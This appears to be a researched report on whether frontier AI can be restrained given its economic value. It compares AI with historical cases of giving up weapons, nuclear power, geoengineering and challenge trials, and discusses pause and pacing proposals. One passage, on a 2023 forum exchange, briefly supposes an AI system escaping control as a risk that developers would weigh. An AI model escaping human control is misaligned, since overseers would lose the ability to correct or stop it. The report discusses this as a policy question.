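# Economic value of advanced AI and the low value of most technologies that were given up

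## What is the argument that AI is too valuable to be held back?

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology, or to do so more slowly. The term covers what an actor chooses freely and what a government or a treaty imposes on it, provided the actor had the means to go ahead. Many of the best-known cases are weapons. For about twenty-five years people have also asked whether restraint could work for artificial intelligence, and today the question mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A frequent answer is that it could not, because AI is worth too much. The argument has three steps:

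1. The technologies that states and societies gave up in the past were of little use to them.
2. Advanced AI is of great use, to almost every industry and every army.
3. Therefore states and companies will not give up advanced AI.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in only four years, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $81 billion in November 2026 (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended that month at about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

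Amodei has drawn a conclusion close to the one above. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation would find it very difficult to put any restraints on it at all. By November he was more definite. Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great and because he believes that people can build it safely. In the same essay he asked for laws that would slow development down and set speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. So he thinks a stop is out of reach and a slowdown is not, which is a narrower claim than that nobody can restrain AI. ("Undesirable" is a separate matter. The three steps are about what states and companies will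 do, whatever they ought to do.)

A law that nobody ever gives up a useful technology would imply that people won't give up AI, but history provides only a past pattern, which supports a forecast only if people dropped those technologies because they had low value. Suppose every house a town has pulled down was small. A large house is safe if the town chose small ones because they were cheap to buy out, but its size won't protect it if the town pulled them down because they stood on a flood plain. In the same way, people could give up AI even if it is enormously useful, if they gave up earlier technologies for a reason that also applies to AI.

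In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that were abandoned or never taken up, for various reasons. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Conflicts of interest within the French state elite ended the hovertrain. Some projects looked unworkable or too expensive to the people who cancelled them, and in a few cases Maas found what appears to be real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

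Low value may still have mattered in many of these cases. The quarrels that ended the hovertrain might not have stopped something that everybody wanted. The version of the argument worth testing seems to be that value may not alone decide whether a technology is given up, but the less valuable the technology is, the less pressure it takes to stop it.

The value of an abandoned technology is also hard to measure. Maas warned that observers look back at a dropped project and assume it was never viable. Restraint can itself keep a technology's value low, as Rick Korzekwa described in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts. Nuclear plants in the United States became cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, engineers had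 fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. Someone who looks only at today's prices may conclude that the country gave up little.

### Forms of restraint and kinds of value

Restraint takes several forms, and they ask for very different sacrifices.

- Sometimes nobody pursues the technology at all. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a nuclear weapon of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and Maas notes that they stayed on the drawing board.
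- A moratorium stops work for a time. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year they replaced the request with safety guidelines.
- A ban on use leaves the knowledge in place and forbids some applications of it. After American forces had seeded clouds over Vietnam, a treaty of 1977 outlawed weather modification as a weapon. Farmers may still seed clouds.
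- A phase-out withdraws something already in service. Italy had working nuclear power stations, voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987 and closed the last station in 1990.

The strongest form of restraint is to forgo a technology, which means leaving it undeveloped or unused indefinitely even though it is feasible. Maas uses "restraint" only in this sense, but here it has a wider meaning. The difference matters because the historical half of the argument is about technologies that people forwent, while many proposals for AI are milder. A pause is a moratorium, a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. A capability cap would limit the capability of new models and allow everything below the limit. Even if no state will ever forgo AI, some might accept a pause or a cap.

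"Value" can mean three things here. Military value is the advantage in war or deterrence that a state expects from a technology and could not get without it. A gigantic bomb has little military value for a state whose existing bombs can already reach and destroy the same targets. Social value is all the benefits a technology brings to everyone, whether or not anyone pays for them. Capturable value is the part of the social value that a particular company or state can keep for itself.

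Something can be worth a great deal to society without earning much for the companies that develop it. Korzekwa gives the example of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. But it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that value, since demand for their vaccines was not changing so quickly. Korzekwa called this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show real resistance to temptation. He also expected companies to capture AI's value more easily than anyone captures the value of nuclear power or of cooling the climate. AI revenues in late 2026 support this so far, and they make AI a harder case for restraint than the ones he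 studied.

### When does an actor hold back?

The following rule is this report's own framing. An actor holds back when the gain it can capture is smaller than the harm it expects to suffer itself plus the penalties it expects from law, norms and rivals. Write *g* for the gain, *h* for the harm and *p* for the penalties, and the condition is

*g* < *h* + *p*

These are expectations, so a false belief has the same effect as a true one. English investors, for example, stayed away from sawmills because of a penalty that did not exist. The expectations that matter are those of whoever decides. A company whose product might do a trillion dollars' worth of damage cannot lose more than it owns, so its *h* may be a small fraction of the total harm. Regulators, by contrast, take the blame when they approve something that goes badly and get little credit when it goes well, as Korzekwa observed. Their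 *g* is therefore close to zero, and a modest fear is enough to make them block a product of great social value.

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a new model and to lose $1 billion of its own from accidents. It will hold back only if it also expects more than $9 billion in penalties. If the prize grows to $100 billion, that threshold rises to $99 billion. A court is unlikely to impose a fine that large, but a government can forbid the sale, which removes most of the gain, or close the company. Korzekwa guessed that Pfizer might not have survived as a company if it had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator and of medical ethics. So the penalty on a firm can grow along with the prize, at least where a government is willing and able to enforce its laws. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he writes that nothing about AI's future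 is inevitable, because new technologies follow the money and regulation changes which uses make money. States have no government above them, so they hold back mostly out of fear of the technology itself, their rivals' response or their own public.

Saying that AI's value makes it harder to restrain could mean that restraint would take larger penalties or stronger fears than it took in the past, or that no penalty or fear that could realistically arise would be enough. The conclusion that AI will not be given up requires the second, stronger claim. A record in which people gave up only technologies of little use supports the first more directly, because it contains no case in which a very large penalty failed to stop people from pursuing a very valuable technology.

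Competitors also need assurance that the others are holding back. Two companies may each prefer that both go slowly, yet still race because neither trusts the other. Inspections can provide that assurance, but they are not enough if each company would go ahead even when certain that its rival had stopped. In that case, somebody also has to raise the penalties.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, sets out a plan, much of which is meant to provide assurance. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest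 Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that the two governments that matter most did not. It says that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this falls short of a promise to hold back.

### The debate since 2000

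Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made the case for holding back dangerous technologies to a wide public in an April 2000 essay in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves. He expected the computing power for an intelligent robot to exist by 2030. He thought defences would be either unworkable or as dangerous as the threat. The only realistic course, he believed, was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

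Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which it made alone and without conditions. Creating such weapons would take enormous effort, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer not making them. In the terms used above, Joy thought that *h* was larger than *g*. He also saw that his own three candidates would be harder to give up, because companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories. The commercial and military uses of the new technologies were also hard to separate, and verifying that everyone had given up the dangerous part would take inspections on an unprecedented scale.

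Within weeks, Max More, a philosopher who spoke for a transhumanist organisation, replied to Joy with the argument from value. He wrote in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies with massive benefits and military uses. He added that if only the responsible gave them up, that would amount to unilateral disarmament. This second point is about the lack of assurance that others would give them up too, and it would hold even if the technologies were worth much less. More did allow for giving up particular dangerous methods where safer ones exist. That October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and he recommended ethical guidelines and oversight.

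Two decades later, Maas argued that restraint is more plausible than people think. In his view, they underestimate how often it happens because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But past restraint was more likely when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff with nothing to sell on the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged these conditions absent or weaker in AI, and the first clearly no longer holds, since AI companies now sell the results of every intermediate step.

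A blunt version of this argument appeared in a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. One participant claimed that nobody had effectively banned any "very powerful, short term useful, profitable or military technologies" in the last 150 years, and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one could find a counterexample. Another participant named human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that industry had to replace with costlier substitutes, but thought the bet was too imprecise to settle. They never settled it. CFCs were useful and profitable, but arguably not "very powerful", while human cloning was promising but had not yet earned anyone much money.

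The other side had two better replies, both about AI itself. First, a moratorium on unsafe systems is less demanding than a ban on the whole technology, so the bet sets too high a standard. Second, AI is profitable only if it is safe, so an actor who believed that a system might escape control would have to subtract that risk from the expected gains. The bet also doesn't account for the number of attempts. If governments have seldom tried to ban anything both powerful and profitable, the lack of successes doesn't show that they would have failed.

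## Were the weapons that states gave up really of little military use?

Rulers have tried to outlaw weapons for centuries, and the results are on record, so weapons are a good test of the argument's first step, that people gave up only what was of little use to them. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) quotes an early version of this claim, made by M. W. Royse in 1928. The Hague peace conferences had condemned expanding bullets and the dropping of explosives from balloons but kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. Looking back at these decisions, Royse concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

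### Three accounts of why bans succeed

Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, went through the rules on weapons from poison and crossbows to nuclear bombs. He picked out six qualities that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon:

- Effectiveness. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies whom nothing else could reach, or because it can win a war. Incendiary weapons reach soldiers inside fortifications, and armies may still use them against military targets despite intense campaigns for a ban.
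- Novelty. The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from the air but resisted them for submarines.
- Deployment. States give up weapons that they have not yet fielded more easily than weapons their forces rely on.
- Medical compatibility. A weapon is harder to ban if army hospitals already know how to treat the wounds it causes.
- Disruptiveness. Powerful states try to suppress weapons that threaten their position, usually without success.
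- Notoriety. Public campaigns and disgust make a ban more likely.

Crootof lists eight factors that make a weapons ban more likely to be enacted and to work. It helps if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, strikes indiscriminately or isn't very effective, and if armies can do the same job by other means. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if an earlier rule covers something similar, if the public cares, and if enough states sign, including the ones that have the weapon. She gives unnecessary suffering little weight on its own, because campaigners have attributed it to nearly every weapon they opposed.

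The third account is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), written for an American defence think tank. It reports that Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor, which is a little stronger than what either of them wrote. Watts says it "may be" the most important, and Crootof declines to weigh her factors against each other. She does observe that most failed bans were aimed at weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, unique in what they could do. Uniqueness matters a good deal, because an effective weapon with a good substitute has little military value in the strict sense.

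Scharre and Lamberth consider both whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether the limit can work (feasibility). Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with its perceived horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, the harm to civilians, or the danger to political stability. Feasibility requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, and states must be able to comply and to see whether others comply. A limit is also more feasible when fewer states need to agree to it.

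They accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to suggest that no weapon with military value can be banned. Their main example is gas. The threat alone forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted.

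### Counting the cases

An appendix to their paper lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, with a verdict on each. By those verdicts, 26 held entirely or mostly, three had partial or mixed success, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and six failed outright. The outcome of the three ancient rules is unknown.

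The appendix has no column for military value, but the case histories usually indicate it. For the 38 attempts with a fairly clear outcome, the table compares the outcome with the military value that the histories describe. The outcomes are Scharre and Lamberth's, but the sorting by value is an interpretation of their prose, and another reader could classify several cases differently.

| Military value in the case histories | Restraint held | Restraint failed, lapsed or collapsed |
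|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 9 | 2 |
| Disputed (poison gas) | 3 | 1 |
| Clear | 9 | 9 |
| Not described | 5 | 0 |

Restraint held in nine of eleven attempts where the weapon had little value and in nine of eighteen where it had clear value. So value seems to matter, but half of the successful attempts involved weapons of clear value.

The nine successes in the third row are weaker than they look. Four limit the testing, spread, location and number of nuclear weapons, but the great powers kept their arsenals throughout. The other five cover expanding bullets, warfare by modifying the environment, blinding lasers, anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions. No great power gave up something it thought it could not replace in any of these five cases. Expanding bullets stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, which is why police forces use them, but an army can fight well without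 them. The United States, Russia and China never signed the land mine treaty.

Some of the verdicts are doubtful. The appendix codes the cluster munitions ban as generally successful, while the text describes it as less successful than the land mine treaty and mentions use by Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia. Counting it as a failure would leave eight successes in eighteen. On the other hand, the treaty limiting missile defences lasted thirty years, and the one banning intermediate-range missiles lasted more than twenty before Russian violations undermined it. Counting those two as successes would instead give eleven. One of the submarine failures is a ban that never took effect. The cases also overlap, since gas appears four times and nuclear weapons at least five, so the proportions are weak evidence and the individual histories are better.

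### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

In 1995 states agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used such a weapon in combat. They added the ban as a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Scharre and Lamberth, blinding lasers would have had military value and many armed forces could have built them. Watts mentions reports that the US Army alone was developing at least ten laser weapons, although these seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical sensors.

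The ban on blinding lasers allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and the United States used such dazzlers in Iraq in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. It also allows blinding as a side effect of other lawful uses of lasers. An army that complies can still disable an enemy soldier and attack enemy optics. The banned lasers were useful, but they added only permanent injury, which has little military value.

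Campaigners drove the bans on blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017). *How not to stop the killer robots*, by Rosert and Sauer, cites research which finds that such campaigns can produce agreements even against the interests of militarily advanced powers. The 1980 convention works by consensus, so a single major power can block a new rule. In 1995, when its members accepted the laser ban, only 14 of them supported a ban on land mines. Supporters then negotiated a separate treaty, which 122 states signed in 1997. It banned a useful weapon, but the states with the strongest armies did not join.

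Biological weapons fit the low-value account well if one looks only at the United States. It renounced them in 1969, and Crootof notes that it had concluded they were of limited military effectiveness. An army might think so, according to Watts, because germs are expensive, act slowly, and can drift back onto the troops who release them. Joy's explanation, that others could too easily copy the weapons, may also be true.

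When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, it was secretly building a huge second-generation weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. Its planners evidently saw more value in biological weapons than the Americans did, or feared that the Americans were cheating too. The convention has no inspections, and a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Scharre and Lamberth code the treaty as generally successful, with exceptions, but the Soviet exception is more informative for testing the link between value and restraint, because the Soviet Union kept its weapons after the United States gave up its own, which it thought had little use.

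### Poison gas

Gas is the most instructive case because states banned it twice, with opposite results. In 1899 they agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. France threw tear gas grenades in the first month of the First World War. Germany fired 3,000 shells of irritant at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 shells of tear gas at the Russians the following January, all without effect. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters holding 170 tons of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that the 1899 agreement covered only projectiles. Within months the British retaliated with chlorine, and by the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells.

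Yet gas had little effect on the outcome of the war. Scharre and Lamberth put gas deaths at about 90,000 out of 17 million, and trained troops with masks seldom died of it. So states broke the first ban to use a weapon that turned out not to be very valuable, though nobody knew that in 1915. Each side wanted a way out of the trenches and feared that the other would find it first, so the gain they expected from gas, the *g* in the rule for holding back, was very large.

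By 1939 expectations of gas had changed. It gained little against soldiers with protective equipment, and the enemy was certain to use gas in return. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had again banned its use, though many states declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first. The major powers each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it on the battlefield. Britain planned to gas captured ports if Germany invaded, because the dockworkers there had no protection. It did not plan to use gas on the beaches, where it expected explosive bombs to work better.

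States that used gas often used it against people who could not respond in kind. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none. Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust but did not use it on armies that could retaliate with gas. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, Iran and Iraq both used it in their war, and Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria, often against civilians. Gas is also much more effective against people without masks. The label "little military use" is therefore too broad, because the same weapon can be nearly worthless against one opponent and very useful against another.

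Supporters of bans can still point to chemical weapons. Crootof notes that these weapons have proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is among the most effective in existence. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of the stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, says the convention shows how strong institutions and a taboo can strengthen the law, and contrasts it with the weakly enforced rule on expanding bullets. But the great powers joined the convention after two world wars had shown them that gas could do little against an equally strong enemy.

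### Submarines and the bombing of cities

In 1899, Russia proposed banning submarines. The proposal failed even though many delegates thought submarines would be good only for defending coasts. Later rules allowed submarines but held them to the same requirements as surface warships, which had to warn a merchant ship, search it for contraband and see that its crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Britain had also armed merchant captains and instructed them to ram submarines, so they could sink one that surfaced.

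German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. In February 1915, after Britain had blockaded Germany, they began sinking merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. They held back at times under American pressure, then dropped all restraint in January 1917. Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines at a conference in 1921–22, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to obey these rules, but it abandoned them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after Pearl Harbor.

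Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of the submarine rules mainly to feasibility, because states could not comply with them in practice. But compliance was impractical because it removed what made submarines valuable. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that submarines limited to attacking warships would have been easier to regulate, but that limit would also have meant giving up the campaign against shipping, Germany's main reason for wanting submarines. In this case it is hard to separate the weapon's military value from the feasibility of restricting it.

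The bombing of cities, by contrast, is evidence that low military value is not enough to secure restraint. German air raids on Britain in the First World War killed about 1,400 people and achieved little militarily. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, where Poland could hardly retaliate, but for a time Germany and Britain spared each other's cities. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. By the end of the war more than 20 German cities were at least 40 percent destroyed, but civilian morale had not broken on either side.

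According to Scharre and Lamberth, the raids on cities were largely ineffective and both governments had wanted to avoid them. The ban on gas held because anyone can see when "no gas" is broken, whereas "only military targets" depends on aim, and bombers in 1940 could not aim accurately. Watts offers an explanation closer to the value argument, that aircraft let armies reach enemies they otherwise could not, so states would never accept limits on aircraft themselves. The two explanations are compatible, since bombers were too useful for any state to ban, and once everybody had them, a rule about where to drop the bombs was too vague to last.

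### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons show most clearly what happens when a weapon is both horrible and decisive. Scharre and Lamberth note that they cause far more suffering than gas, but that states have kept them because no other weapon does what they do. Watts remarks that not even the prospect of human annihilation persuaded the nuclear powers to accept a specific ban on their use.

Even so, states have limited these weapons in other ways. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have the bomb within a few decades, but only nine have it today. Scharre and Lamberth credit much of this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. They say it helped to contain or reverse programmes in several countries, including Libya, South Korea and South Africa. The United States and the Soviet Union, later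 Russia, also capped and then cut the number of their launchers and warheads. Only two parties had to agree, and each could count the other's missiles by satellite.

The bomb would have had some value for the countries that went without it. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes that Maas counted are probably the best evidence that governments can forgo something of great military value. But some of these governments could rely on an ally's arsenal, and others faced heavy pressure from states that already had the bomb. The caps are easier to explain, because another thousand warheads add very little for a state that can already destroy its rival.

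The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a similar cap on the most prized weapons of its time, limiting the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for five powers to avoid a ruinous arms race. The limits lasted fourteen years, until Japan, which had always resented its smaller share, let them expire. So a weapon's value has been a much bigger obstacle to giving it up than to limiting its numbers.

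### How far can the record be trusted?

A ban can make a weapon look less valuable, as restraint did for American nuclear power. Nobody improves a forbidden weapon, trains troops to use it or learns what it does in battle, so later observers see only a crude device or one that was never built. In Japan, for example, tens of thousands of soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After 1607 the shogun's government brought gunsmiths under its control and ordered almost no guns, and the country fought so few wars over the next two and a half centuries that it rarely needed them. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while the American guns fired 64-pound shot. Someone who judged firearms by Japan's guns would have thought the country had given up very little.

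This bias makes the historical finding look stronger than it is, because some weapons in the "little value" row may have been worth more than they seem. It affects the estimates for blinding lasers and weapons on the moon, which nobody has tried in war, but has little effect on the estimate for gas, which armies used on an enormous scale and kept developing after the ban.

Bans also change how horrifying people find a weapon. Crootof notes that the land mine treaty is widely credited with the growing stigma on mines, and that military manuals now tend to say biological weapons are forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty that bans them. Because part of the disgust came after the bans, people looking back may think that a weapon has to disgust nearly everyone before states will ban it, and so think restraint was harder than it was.

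The records are also incomplete. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, including civilian ones, which is more than three times the number in Scharre and Lamberth's appendix, but he can't list ideas that engineers dropped before writing anything down. It is hard to tell whether the missing cases would strengthen or weaken the link between low value and restraint. Most forgotten ideas were probably bad, which would strengthen it, but a promising weapon that a ministry quietly shelved out of fear would also leave few traces.

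States seldom try to ban the weapons they value most. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception and unrestricted competition as the norm, and the Hague conferences placed no limits on the shells and torpedoes that Royse discusses. The eighteen attempts to limit weapons of clear value are therefore a favourable sample, because in each case somebody thought a limit was worth proposing. If states had also tried to ban the tank and the machine gun, the share of successes would almost certainly be lower, so in this respect the record understates how much a weapon's value protects it.

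Most judgements of a weapon's usefulness are made by people who already know whether the ban held, and this hindsight exaggerates how often successful bans covered weapons of little use. If historians explain every successful ban by saying that the weapon can't have been much use, the finding becomes true by definition. Crootof cites one scholar who attributes the success of the land mine treaty to the declining military utility of mines, while the United States was arguing at length that they had military value. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many countries signed after the Cold War because they weren't using mines anyway. By 2014, Finland and Ukraine had both suggested that they might leave the treaty, and mines became more valuable again when Russia invaded Ukraine.

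Hindsight can have the opposite effect for bans that failed. Gas now seems too poor a weapon to have been worth breaking a promise for in 1915, but at the time it looked like a way to win the war. The best correction would be to judge a weapon's value only by what governments believed when they made the decision. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) predicted that states would resist a ban on these weapons mainly because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. A government that doesn't yet know what a weapon can do has a reason to keep it, and by the time the government finds out, its forces may depend on the weapon.

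## Has any technology of great civilian value been held back?

Governments are almost the only buyers of heavy weapons, but anyone who expects to profit from a civilian technology can pursue it. An example of people holding back a civilian technology of great value would therefore count against the argument more than the record of weapons does. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for such examples and studied solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. These are the case studies that Korzekwa summarised.

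Heninger's series for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), looks for cases that meet a strict test. Somebody must have had reason to expect substantial value for themselves (a large *g* in the rule for holding back) and must have held back because of harms that would not directly affect them (a small *h*), so that law, norms or conscience made the difference. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations project*, the group found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. Three cases chosen in this way can show that such restraint happens, but not how often. Korzekwa warned that his summary was "somewhat more confident than my beliefs".

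### Solar geoengineering

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. Heninger put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit, mostly avoided climate damage, at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. He also allowed up to about $100 billion a year for indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the benefit would be about nine times the cost.

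The ranges are wide, and the benefit depends on how much damage warming would otherwise do. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that wealth, technology and infrastructure already soften the impact of climate hazards, and that activists and the media have exaggerated present-day harm. If so, geoengineering would prevent less damage. Heninger judged its risks, which include shifts in rainfall and dependence on it for the foreseeable future, to be much smaller than those of letting warming continue. Many climate scientists disagree, or at least don't want to try it to find out.

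Scientists were the first to hold geoengineering back. Until 2006 a taboo kept the number of papers on it to one or two a year. Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published one that year, and by 2009 the yearly count had passed 50. But most climate scientists still opposed the idea when Heninger wrote, the UN climate panel's reports did not recommend experiments, and public funders rarely paid for them. Campaigners also opposed the few outdoor tests that researchers proposed. In 2011 a British research council postponed a plan to spray a little water from a balloon a kilometre up, saying that the team had not discussed it enough with the public. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after representatives of the indigenous Saami and environmental groups objected.

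Nobody has measured the risks outdoors, which now gives governments a respectable reason to do nothing. Heninger thinks this is the most effective argument against deployment. The lack of measurements is partly a result of the opposition to research.

### Nuclear power

Countries differ so much over nuclear power that its failures are hard to blame on the technology alone. France turned to it after the oil crisis of 1973, without a public or parliamentary debate, and gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italian voters rejected it after the Chernobyl accident, and in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of those voting turned down a plan for new reactors. An Italian government that wanted to build reactors, and so had reason to estimate high, had put the cost of the first rejection at more than €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to €1.8 billion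 a year.

Germany also decided to close its nuclear plants after Fukushima. Economists estimated that closing about half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. They put the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion a year.

In the United States, protesters stopped individual nuclear plants from the early 1960s but never won a national ban, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Most of the restraint came from safety rules, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger wasn't sure whether activists had intended this or whether the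 commission had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

He estimated the American loss by supposing that, under better rules, nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity. That is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour comes to $16 billion a year. The switch would also avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage and 20,000 early deaths. The direct saving is uncertain because published estimates of what nuclear electricity costs, or could cost, range from $30 to almost $200 a megawatt-hour. If the plants replaced natural gas instead of coal, the direct saving would be close to zero.

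#### How limits on building raised the cost

Korzekwa's claim that restraint made nuclear power worse as well as rarer rests on its cost curve. For many products, the cost per unit falls by a constant share each time the total ever produced doubles. If *C* is the cost of a kilowatt of capacity and *X* the capacity built so far, the curve is

*C* = *aX*^*b*

Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^*b*, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^*b*, which engineers call the learning rate.

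Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, fitted this curve to reactors in seven countries that had built 58 percent of the world's power reactors. The American learning rate was 23 percent until around the late 1960s, when builders worldwide had started about 32 gigawatts. After that it was −94 percent, so each further doubling of world capacity nearly doubled the cost. The French rate fell from 34 percent to −28 percent. South Korea, which started building in 1972 when costs were already high, achieved 33 percent.

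Lang then extended the early American trend to 2015. World capacity had doubled almost four more times by then, and a saving of 23 percent at each doubling would have brought the cost down to $349 a kilowatt, roughly a tenth of the actual figure. This is a very long extrapolation, and Lang did not investigate why the trend had reversed. He took his data from an earlier study, and Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that it included misleading figures from early experimental and demonstration reactors and masked the true cost of construction. If the first small plants were unusually expensive, costs before 1970 fell partly because companies stopped building prototypes.

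Slower growth in electricity demand, along with regulation, helped stop reactor construction. According to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), American electricity demand grew by 7.3 percent a year in the 1960s but only 2.8 percent in the 1980s, and a power company whose sales grow slowly needs few new plants of any kind. Coal plants also became more expensive after 1968. But according to the published version of Lang's article, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, the cost of coal plants less than doubled, while that of American reactors begun between 1968 and 1978 rose about sevenfold. General inflation in construction therefore explains only a small part of the increase for reactors. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke (2026) points to countries that avoided the escalation and concludes that it was a policy choice.

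The evidence seems good enough to say that restraint slowed nuclear technology, but not by how much. A company that builds one reactor in twenty years loses its experienced crews and suppliers and never gets to correct the mistakes in its first design.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, so the trial needs far fewer people and can finish in two months. Researchers have run challenge trials for malaria, cholera, influenza and other diseases. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that about 30 start each year, around 2 percent of all trials on infectious diseases.

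In the United States, institutional review boards decide whether research on people is ethical. Congress created them in 1974 after several scandals, including one in which researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. The boards don't have to justify their decisions, and nobody can appeal them. Like regulators, they take the blame when research causes harm but get little credit when it succeeds.

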